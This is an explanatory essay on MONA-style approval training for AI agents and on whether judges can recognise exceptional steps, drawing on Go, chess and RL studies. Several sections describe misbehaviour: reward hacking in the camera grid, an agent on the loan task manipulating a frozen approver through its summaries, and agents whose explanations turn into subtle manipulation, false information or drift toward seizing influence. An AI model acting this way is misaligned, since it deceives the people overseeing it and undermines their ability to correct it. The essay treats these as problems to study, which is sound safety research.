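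A stronger predictor raises the limit on how capable the agent can become, but the judge may not see the reasons for its forecast. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that the summaries contain the forbidden information and correctly predict a high reward. The judge would then approve the summaries without knowing why they work.

The ceiling doesn't rise steadily down the table. Having the judge finish the task personally is less safe than having the judge forecast, yet C scores 30% because the result depends on the judge's own play. Finishing the task does make the judge more accurate, which helped a lot in Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon experiment.

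Farquhar and colleagues tested this kind of approval on the loan task, with a frozen copy of the model making the decisions in place of the judge. The agent learned to sway the frozen copy through its summaries, and the forbidden characteristic affected decisions again. One-step training had removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its later steps, but the agent still had an incentive to manipulate whoever finished the task.

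With the fifth method, the scores improve as the agent does, so the agent can keep improving over many rounds, much as AlphaZero did. In a perfect simulator, this method gives the agent similar incentives to ordinary reinforcement learning, including the incentive to cheat. If the simulator is imperfect, the agent at least can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. The sixth method is ordinary reinforcement learning and has none of MONA's benefits.

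### Approval from a trained model

People can't approve every step of a long training run, so a trained model would probably have to supply most of the approvals. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this on the camera grid by training two simple classifiers on recorded attempts. For any step, one predicted the probability that the attempt would end as intended, and the other the probability that it would end in cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so a step with predictions of 60% and 10% scored 0.5.

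| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team released from runs of about a million training steps, whereas Heath's run had only 1,536. With longer training, learned approval may therefore do much better than 11.9%. The absence of cheating is not very reassuring, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance of scoring twice. Heath makes the same point and says that longer training might bring out either competence or cheating. Most settings had only one training run, so luck may also have affected the results.

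Another limitation of the design is that somebody has to recognise cheating in the recorded attempts to train the second classifier. This is easy on a grid with a blocked camera, but MONA is meant for situations where people can't recognise the cheating.

### Can a judge foresee enough?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that one-step training requires too much of the judge. The judge has to anticipate every mechanism that the agent should learn to use, whereas a judge of outcomes only has to recognise a good result and can leave the training process to work out which steps led to it. Even an email is easier to judge after the reply has arrived. Ngo thought that judging each step in advance would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades, because somebody would first have had to understand the advantages of its moves.

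Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that training on approval seriously handicaps an agent if people can specify the right reward. But some results take a century to arrive, so any method requires someone to forecast them. To solve the capability problem, Shah proposed making the judge stronger than the agent, for instance with AI assistance. The agent could then become superhuman while remaining less capable than its judge. It could still surprise the judge with strategies the judge would have found with more time.

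Shah conceded that when agents are more capable than their judges, developers would have to hope that the training generalises well, and one-step training would have little or no advantage. This is more cautious than Lindner, who hopes to train an agent to do research much better than Lindner can. The policy improvement theorem supports that hope only if a person's scores remain accurate when the agent proposes steps that the person would not have considered.

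Ngo also doubted that the handicap buys any safety. Let M(s, a) be the approval for step a in situation s, let s′ be the next situation, and let γ be the discount factor. Then ordinary reinforcement learning has the same best policy if its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in s′)

Suppose a step has an approval of 0.6 and leads to a situation where the best next step has an approval of 0.9. With γ at 1, the equivalent reward for the first step is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Ordinary training adds the 0.9 still to come, which gives 0.6 again. So one-step training doesn't by itself rule out any behaviour, and any safety it offers must come from the approvals people actually give.

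Shah accepted the mathematics but defended approval on the grounds that a small human error in a reward can encourage disastrous behaviour, while a small error in approval rarely does. In one experiment, a program in a boat-racing game collected points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. A judge approving each action would not have approved the circling. Ngo replied that a judge who watched that carefully could also have corrected the reward.

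Ngo also worried about manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the judge scores each paragraph by imagining the rest of the book. In Filan's retelling to Lindner, the judge might foresee a bestseller without realising that it will contain propaganda for AI, or might even be persuaded by the propaganda while imagining it. The agent would then learn to plan the propaganda, even though it gets credit for only one paragraph at a time. Lindner agreed that the best policy under such approvals might do this, but he thought training was unlikely to find that policy, because every small change towards it would have to look better to the judge than the alternatives.

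Ngo thought that vague forecasts would not solve the problem. A judge's forecast that left out the details of the propaganda would also leave out the details needed to teach an agent to build a rocket, where a choice of bolts may matter months later. Ngo probably overstated the difficulty, because engineers approve a rocket in stages and the agent can explain why it wants a certain bolt. But explanations help only when the judge can follow them, so the judge's understanding limits the agent even if the judge doesn't have to predict every detail.

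Ngo and Shah ended up largely agreeing on what they disagreed about. Ngo thought that useful approval is always based on estimating consequences, so it's better to observe them. Shah thought that a judge more intelligent than the agent could also give useful feedback in other ways.

### A price that might be infinite

Byrnes accepts in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that one-step training solves one real problem. It would stop an AI from drifting into seizing money or influence through small steps that went unnoticed and earned rewards. But Byrnes expects that, at the level of ability where safety really matters, the loss of capability would be very large and "potentially infinite", meaning that such an AI could do nothing of significance. Byrnes assumes here that future AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does during its lifetime, by reinforcement and with a model of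 the world, and says that the estimate may not hold for language models.

Other parts of the essay suggest that the agent could learn a good deal. Before proposing a step, the agent may think for five hours in ways that nobody can follow, as long as it has no contact with the outside world. Training rewards the thinking behind a good proposal, so the agent is encouraged to plan, find new ways of solving problems and notice its own confusion. It could become far better than the judge at all of these, provided that each finished proposal still made sense to the judge.

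The same training encourages the agent to learn how the judge thinks. Byrnes expects the agent's explanations of its proposals to turn gradually into subtle manipulation, and into false information wherever the judge can't check. Byrnes considers this deception much less dangerous than an agent manipulating people into helping it escape. But it could still stop progress, because once the agent gets more reward by improving its explanations than by improving its ideas, further training no longer improves the ideas.

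### Seeing the result but not the route

A judge with more foresight isn't always a better one. Filan imagined an agent that proposes a new corporate structure that would make large profits through something shady. A judge with little foresight sees no particular benefit in the structure and doesn't reward it. A judge with excellent foresight sees both the profit and where it comes from, and disapproves. A judge with moderate foresight sees the profit but not the shady part, and approves.

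Lindner thought this middle case less likely than the other two, but agreed that a prediction market could be an example of it. Filan suggested another example, in which the agent sets up a second optimiser, such as a computer program or a company, and gives it a target. The judge can be confident that the optimiser will reach its target without knowing how. Lindner replied that such a judge is in effect giving the outcome reward in advance. Lindner called avoiding this the key problem in designing approval, and the team had no general solution to it.

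The middle case matters for capability because the obvious way to make the agent more capable is to give the judge more foresight. Replacing a limited judge with a better forecaster may do that, but may also move the agent from the first case into the middle one. The developer could tell the judge to distrust any favorable forecast that nobody can explain. However, Filan noted that an agent with an unusual business plan would then perform worse whenever the forecast was right.

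### A test with Go

Filan proposed an experiment to test some of these arguments. Researchers would start with a Go program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, a good player but much weaker than a professional. They would train a new program using the first program's evaluations as the approval, then measure how much stronger than the 5-dan level it becomes. In a variant, the judge would look some moves ahead before scoring. Lindner thought a good approval signal might take a program to a significantly superhuman level, although it would miss some exceptionally good moves. Filan said the training would need a lot of computing power but a graduate student could probably manage it, and Lindner noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo already exist.

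The choice of judge would strongly affect the result. A one-step learner could not improve on a 5-dan program that already scores every legal move and plays the best one. Human amateurs normally consider only a few moves, so a program that imitates them may be a fairer test.

The test would be more informative if the experimenters also trained one program to imitate the judge's moves and another on the results of finished games. Comparing the approval-trained program with these two would show how much of the benefit of outcome training it keeps. Training with intermediate horizons of 5, 10 or 20 moves could then show how much real lookahead it takes to make up for a mediocre judge. The camera grid suggests that a little lookahead may help a lot, but its longest attempts lasted 50 moves, and a typical game of Go lasts about 200.

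If an agent trained on a 5-dan player's evaluations reached professional strength, that would be good evidence for Lindner's optimism. A gain of only a rank or two would favour Ngo's view, at least for judges without assistance.

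## Would human judges have approved AlphaGo's Move 37?

The 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, is the best-known example of a step that a program might never have learned from human approval. The move astonished the experts who were watching, but not all of them thought it was bad.

### The move

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Areas next to the edge take fewer stones to surround, so players usually begin in the corners and along the sides, on the third and fourth lines from the edge. A row of stones on the third line surrounds two points of territory per stone, and a row on the fourth line surrounds three.

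Lee, playing White, had a stone on the fourth line on the right-hand side. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a black stone diagonally next to it on the fifth line. A shoulder hit pushes the opponent towards the edge, where they gain territory, and gives the player stones that face the centre and may help in later fights. It is normally played closer to the edge, as a contributor to the online discussion *What was so great about move 37* points out. Against a stone on the third line, it concedes about two points for each stone the opponent adds along the side. AlphaGo's conceded three, in exchange for influence in the centre that might never become territory. The move also seemed unconnected with AlphaGo's previous moves, which had been in the lower half of the board.

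One English-language commentator called the move very surprising, and the other thought it was a mistake. Google Arts & Culture quotes a commentator who said "I think we're seeing an original move" while checking the screens for an error. Lee was out of the room at the time and spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply after coming back. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo in October and had since helped test it, also found the move odd at first. After about ten seconds, he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board.

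According to Google, the chance of a human playing Move 37 was 1 in 10,000. That figure describes how rarely people would come up with the move, not how they would rate it once they saw it. It also doesn't mean the move was beyond human ability, since Google gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

AlphaGo won the second game, and Google DeepMind (2026) says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position. But a win is weak evidence for any single move, since the stronger player can win despite a poor one. Later programs provide a better test. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyses the game with KataGo, an open-source program much stronger than AlphaGo was then. KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played the same move. Filan told Lindner that modern programs rate Move 37 as good,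 but not all of AlphaGo's strange moves. A judge who approved every surprising move would therefore have approved some mistakes.

### Would an expert have scored it highly?

Farquhar and colleagues write that Move 37 looked like a blunder at first, and that a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous it was. If they are right, a program trained on human approval would probably never have learned to play it.

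Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought Move 37 was a poor example of this problem. In the video of the match, Lee returns to the board and thinks hard, whereas a player who had just seen his opponent blunder would have been delighted. The commentators find the move unusual but seem to make some sense of it. Filan expected a 5-dan amateur to score it low but thought a top professional in March 2016 might have scored it high.

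The commentators' reactions fit either view. In the online discussion, the contributor says they went from "misclick" to "I don't understand" to "this is known to be bad", and finally to surprised respect. A judge's score would therefore have depended on how long they thought about the move.

These experts also knew that the move came from AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee the day before, so they had good reason to look for a hidden purpose. A program early in training has no such reputation, and most of its strange moves are bad. If a beginner had played Move 37, the commentators might never have revised their first judgment that it was a mistake. Even once the program is strong, a MONA judge should not approve its moves on trust. Fan Hui's quick recognition is even less typical, since he had spent months playing against AlphaGo.

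A fairer test would have hidden the player's identity and mixed the move with other candidate moves. It is too late to run that test with Move 37 because every professional knows it.

### Why "not a blunder" is not enough

Filan conceded that even if the experts didn't think the move was a blunder, they didn't understand why it was the best one. Training needs judges who can recognise the best move, because it reinforces whichever step scores highest. Suppose a professional gives an ordinary move a 52% chance of winning. The professional can't tell whether a strange move is brilliant, with a 60% chance, or poor, with a 40% chance, and so gives it 50%. That estimate is fair, but one-step training on these scores teaches the model to play the ordinary move.

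If the strange move really gives a 54% chance of winning, the program has given up two percentage points in one game. It can make up for that with small improvements on many other moves. This fits Lindner's expectation that such a program could become significantly superhuman despite missing some exceptionally good moves.

That is less likely if judges undervalue a whole type of move that comes up in every game. Their error then hurts the program's play each time, and the program never reaches the positions in which it could learn how to follow up such a move.

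### Openings that need ten moves of explanation

Professionals had studied Go openings for centuries. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes his reaction that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Filan thinks some of the openings that AI introduced are harder for human judges to evaluate than Move 37. An expert sees the first move and thinks of a reply that seems to refute it, but the program then plays a move the expert hadn't considered. After this happens twice more, the expert realises that the first move was better than it looked. Filan estimates that looking about ten moves ahead would often be enough to see this.

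Ten moves is still a lot for an unaided judge. Even with only three options at each turn, there are about 59,000 (3¹⁰) possible sequences. Experts cope by ignoring moves that look unpromising, but these openings work because of replies that experts ignore. If a line contains three such replies and the judge would find each one time in three, the judge would find the whole line only one time in 27. If someone plays the line out on a board, the judge only has to recognise each reply as it appears, which is much easier.

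Looking ten moves ahead might not have helped a judge assess Move 37. If the stone's value only became clear a hundred moves later, nobody could have calculated it in advance. Fan Hui seems to have recognised a pattern in the stones instead. A judge may therefore need calculation to assess some exceptional moves and a better feel for the position to assess others.

Expert disapproval can also remove a move from play. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives an example from 1996, when Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised the eighth move of a certain opening. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. Beheim doesn't say whether the criticism was right. Once professionals had stopped playing the move, their results could no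 longer show that the criticism was wrong. A fixed judge can likewise train a program to stop playing a move, so that the program's results can no longer show that the judge was wrong.

Ke Jie's remark probably overstates how wrong people had been. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, mainly by their first two moves. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon fell back to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no new family of openings appeared. Programs that had never seen a human game also settled on openings much like the human ones, which suggests people had judged the first few moves fairly well. But two moves are too few to show most of what Filan described, and Beheim agrees that AI has improved many well-known later sequences.

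### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

A judge who can't recognise exceptional moves might learn to. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

The team first had to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. When AlphaZero's network reads a position, it produces a long list of internal numbers, z. Its search also finds a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights v, as many of them zero as possible, that satisfies

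v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each move, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one. Such a v measures something that the preferred plan has more of than the alternatives. The team called it a concept.

Schut and colleagues tried to teach these concepts to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions, and removed the 97.6% that were useless for teaching. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because these were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

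Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
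|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The study is a proof of concept, since it had only four players and no comparison group that studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A judge with that habit could also approve strange moves that are bad.

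In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero planned to move it further, let Black drive it back with a pawn, and only then put it on the grandmaster's square. This detour weakens the black king's defences by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks pointless. In one continuation, White then gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and has the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The sacrifice comes eight moves after the bishop move, counting both players' moves, which is close to Filan's figure of ten for Go openings. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever.

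Seeing the lines did not always help. In another puzzle, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's quiet pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep extra material. According to AlphaZero's analysis, the rook was badly placed there, and White could keep advancing the pawn. The grandmaster had found an apparent refutation and stopped looking, as Filan's experts did with the openings.

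An earlier account of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), adds that after the teaching, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. A judge who likewise noticed a good move but ranked another above it would not teach a program to play Move 37. But the grandmasters had to find the moves themselves, and they might have done better at scoring moves that someone else proposed.

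### How professionals changed after AlphaGo

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using up to 60 moves from each game. The Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the human's move and after its own best move. The human move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if the chances are 52% and 55%, the move scores 97.

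The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose markedly after 2016. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises two related studies. In one, move quality began to improve after a free AI program came out in 2017, and within two years it had levelled off about two percentage points higher. In the other, players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. The programs therefore probably caused the improvement.

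Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves historically new. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09. Novel moves also came earlier in the game than before.

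Professionals seem to have become better at judging unfamiliar moves for themselves, rather than just memorising moves that their programs recommended. The quality of their moves rose even among the 60% that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, where players could hardly have memorised the right answer because about 99% of games are unique by move 21. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, dated just before the AI era, so that moves copied from those games would no longer count as novel. The increase in novelty hardly changed. KataGo may rate moves similarly to the programs the professionals trained with, which would raise their scores a little, but it is so much stronger than any human that this is unlikely to explain the whole rise in quality.

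The best players can now compete with KataGo when they have a small head start. Lantz's *Go Lives* describes a 2026 match in which the Korean champion Shin Jinseo began with a two-stone handicap, roughly one extra move, and won two of three games. A panel of such players would probably judge a move like Move 37 much better than the commentators did in 2016.

But all these players learned from programs that were already superhuman. The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's best lines, and Go professionals could use a program to see what would follow almost any move. Judges who are training the first superhuman system in their field can learn only from that system, whose strange steps are at first mostly mistakes, and from seeing what its steps lead to. This can work quickly in Go, where a game is over within hours. During his five months of playing AlphaGo, Fan Hui rose from 633rd in the world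 rankings to the 300s. There is little evidence yet from other fields. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) describes games as a rare example of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems.

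## Why are rare, exceptional steps hard to reward?

Training can miss a step like AlphaGo's Move 37 for three reasons. The learner may never try it, the judge may score it too low, or the judge may be unable to tell it from the many bad steps that look similar. Trying more steps doesn't help if the judge rejects the good one, and a judge with no bias against unusual steps may still be unable to tell which are exceptional.

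### Steps the learner never tries

Google put the probability of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. A learner that takes some step with that probability has about a 90% chance of never taking it in 1,000 attempts (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). It would need about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of taking the step at least once, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

One success is rarely enough to teach a model a rare step, because it changes the network only slightly. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes it takes. Small language models played text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Keys sometimes jam, so one failure means little, but after two failures it is better to try a hammer. The researchers controlled how often the models' first training games showed this switch from key to hammer, then trained the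 models with GRPO, rewarding only escapes from the room.

When the switch made up 1 in 23 of the relevant decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. Training instead reduced the switch's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works.

The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch, and about 80 gave it a 90% chance. A second winning switch in the same group added little. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch in groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 in groups of 256. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before.

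If the same threshold applied to a step with a probability of 1 in 10,000, training in groups of eight would need about 350,000 attempts. This estimate is only an illustration, because the figure of 35 comes from this puzzle and this training recipe.

Random noise lets AlphaGo Zero avoid this problem because a Go position has at most 361 moves, so even random guesses soon cover them all. Random changes to a research proposal, however, mostly produce nonsense.

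### Can training go beyond the starting model?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model anything it could not already do on a lucky attempt. Nearly all the evidence concerns outcome rewards, but it also matters for step-wise rewards, because they can't reinforce a step the model never takes either.

The dispute began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models k attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. The trained models beat the models they had started from when each had one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The starting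 models were also quite likely to write the same solutions as the trained models. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts tested.

One reply is that the starting models often reached correct answers by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this count, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its starting model even at 1,024 attempts. However, Wen and colleagues used a language model to check the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand, and for 24 of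 25 school problems they found at least one valid solution from the starting model.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built tasks in which they could rule out luck. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, they taught a model to shorten strings of letters with simple rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then set problems whose ordinary solutions were too long for the space allowed. The starting model failed the 32 hardest problems in all 1,024 attempts. After training on final answers alone, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had invented valid shortcuts that were absent from its earlier training, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step, but each shortcut combined rules the model already knew.

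Partial credit can also help a model learn a step it might otherwise never find. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on puzzles in an invented programming language. At first, the model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, so a pass-or-fail reward had nothing to reinforce. Rewarding the share of tests a program passed got the model started, but it still almost never wrote a fully correct program. After the researchers switched to a pass-or-fail reward, fewer than 1% of programs passed for about 450 training steps, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. A judge who approves promising steps could provide a similar start. In related tests, though, trained models remained weak at problems that called for an unconventional solution, the kind that matters most here.

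The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training (2026)* compares reinforcement learning before and after a model is trained on written solutions to the same questions. Reinforcement learning after that training mostly made the model produce existing solutions more often, while reinforcement learning before it raised success with both one attempt and 32.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questioned the evidence on both sides. Of nine published models, only one showed statistical evidence of falling behind its starting model, and that evidence disappeared after a correction for the number of tests. Limits on answer length had also distorted the comparisons, because starting models write longer solutions and run out of space more often. With longer limits and 1,060 new problems, two small models did fall behind, somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts,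 but two larger ones did not.

Yang also traced the losses to problems where the trained models settled on one wrong answer. This happened on 2 to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve, and the trained models still got most of these wrong when Yang supplied the beginning of a correct solution. On average, training helped with hard problems, and it made most rare successes more common. But of two contest problems that a starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each, the trained model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

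The sceptical view still has support. *What Broke & Why (2026)* reports on a 14-billion-parameter model whose success rate rose by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. Those rates would match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem. Yang's controlled runs are stronger evidence of a loss, because four versions of GRPO fell behind at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

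Current evidence suggests that training mostly makes a model more likely to take steps it already takes occasionally, and can combine these into new steps if the task requires it. Raising the probability of a brilliant step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 could turn a mediocre system into a superhuman one, even though it would count as learning nothing new by Yue's test.

### Why judges underrate unusual steps

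Suppose the learner does try the exceptional step, and a trained model scores it. If one line in 10,000 is exceptional, a set of 800,000 labelled lines, as large as the one Lightman and colleagues gathered, contains about 80 exceptional lines. If annotators mislabel 1% of lines, about 8,000 of the labels are wrong. The scoring model could get all 80 exceptional lines wrong and still be right about 99.99% of all lines, so training does little to teach it what makes the exceptional ones good. It has to score them by their similarity to familiar examples, and most strange-looking lines in its training data were mistakes.

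Developers know that step-wise reward models are unreliable on unusual input. *Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find the first mistake in a failed solution, which a stronger model then corrects. Because scores for outliers are unstable, the method favours repairing solutions of typical length. A solution two standard deviations from the average in both steps and tokens keeps only 2% of its selection score. The method made the learner's solutions 13.5% more varied overall than GRPO did, but it achieved this partly by avoiding the most unusual attempts.

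Human judges may have a similar weakness. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers as judges and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, with the applicants' names removed. To measure each proposal's novelty, they had a librarian tag it with standard medical keywords, then calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

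Boudreau and colleagues found that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for the topic, the author's record and other features. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty came from the most novel fifth of proposals. The researchers concluded that collecting more opinions would not remove this kind of bias, because the reviewers share it.

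Without the adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. If they are, the reviewers were right to mark them down as a group, but any exceptional proposal among them would be underrated.

Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a difference of about one point between the most distant proposals and the closest. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more flaws in work they know well. The person most qualified to judge an exceptional step may therefore also have the most objections to it.

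### When a good idea hides a better one

Experts can also miss a step because they already have a satisfactory one in mind. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a five-move pattern that every trained player knows, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win.

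| Level | Found the shorter win | Other experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not asked |
| International masters | 50% | 86% |
| Masters | 18% | 74% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 59% |

When the researchers moved one piece so that the familiar pattern no longer worked, all the players who had missed the shorter win found it. The familiar solution had reduced strong players to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. All of them said they had looked for something better, so they had not simply stopped at the first answer. *Why good thoughts block better ones (2008)* describes a follow-up that tracked players' eyes. Experts who reported searching for a better move kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for the move they had already found.

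The effect has a limit. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) found that every expert avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. Experts seem to be most at risk when their usual approach works reasonably well, because nothing prompts them to doubt it.

These players had to find the better solution, whereas a judge used in training only has to score it. The 12 experts who made the predictions in the table had seen both solutions, and they greatly overestimated how many players would find the shorter one. One said that no master would miss it. The shorter win apparently looked obvious once they had seen it, which supports the idea that judging is easier than inventing. But a judge who sees only the first move of an unfamiliar plan still has to find the rest, as with the Go openings that AI introduced.

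### Steps that only make other steps possible

Some steps score badly because they achieve nothing by themselves. Building a microscope, for example, reveals nothing about cells until somebody uses it. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) studies automated scientists that choose experiments by how much information they expect to gain within a fixed number of steps.

Suppose a scientist wants to answer a yes-or-no question with 99% confidence. A weak test uses 1 unit of resources and gives the right answer 51% of the time, so the scientist would need about 5,600 tests on average. The scientist could instead build an instrument in three stages that use 10 units each, then make one decisive measurement that uses 1 unit, for a total of 31. A scoring rule that looks only two steps ahead doesn't reach the measurement, so it gives the first stage of building the same score as using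 10 units on nothing, and the weak test always scores higher.

Looking further ahead would solve this example, but Hassoon and Dredze prove that for any fixed number of steps, there is a longer chain of preparations on which the rule fails. The loss can be arbitrarily large. They don't show that real science often has this structure, and their proof covers only rules that score the information gained within that number of steps. A human judge can approve a microscope because microscopes are known to be useful. That judgment is hardest for a completely new kind of instrument, whose uses nobody has thought of yet.

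### Telling brilliance from error

Now suppose the judge has no bias and sees every step. Let one step in 10,000 be exceptional, and let the judge recognise half of the exceptional steps while wrongly approving 1% of the others. Out of a million steps, the judge approves these:

| | Number of steps | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 100 | 50 |
| Not exceptional | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 50 of the 10,049 approved steps are exceptional, or about 0.5%. For half of the approvals to be right, the judge could wrongly approve only about 50 of the 999,900 other steps, which is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Few people are that reliable. Recognising more of the exceptional steps would hardly help, because a judge who caught all 100 but wrongly approved as many other steps as before would still be right in only about 1% of approvals.

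If someone can test the approved steps, 0.5% is enough to make the judge very useful, because finding one exceptional step takes about 200 tests instead of 10,000. A chemist who can run 200 reactions a week could do that in about a week. But 0.5% is not enough for one-step training on approval, which includes no such test, so the learner just takes more steps of the kind the judge approves.

Whether to approve these steps then depends on how much a good one gains and a bad one loses. If an exceptional step gains 100 units and a wrongly approved one loses 1, the 50 good steps gain 5,000 units and the 9,999 bad ones lose almost 10,000, so the approved steps average about −0.5 units. A careful judge who knows these odds would score all of them, including the 50 exceptional ones, below an ordinary step worth 0. If exceptional steps were worth more than 200 units each, the same judge should approve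 the whole group, even though nearly all of the steps would fail.

Adding a second judge would help if the two made independent errors. A second judge with the same error rates would pass 25 of the 50 exceptional steps and about 100 of the 9,999 others, so 20% of the steps approved by both would be exceptional. In practice, judges share many errors, and each further check rejects half of the remaining exceptional steps.

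### Why harder optimisation makes it worse

Training changes the mix of steps the learner proposes, so the errors that matter are increasingly those among the top-scoring steps. The calculation left this out because it used a fixed mix.

Suppose the judge scores almost every step perfectly, but gives the highest possible score to one step in 1,000 that is only average. The learner proposes some number of candidate steps and takes the one with the highest score. The table gives values in standard deviations above the average candidate, assuming that they are normally distributed.

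| Candidates | Chance that at least one fools the judge | Average true value of the chosen step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0 |

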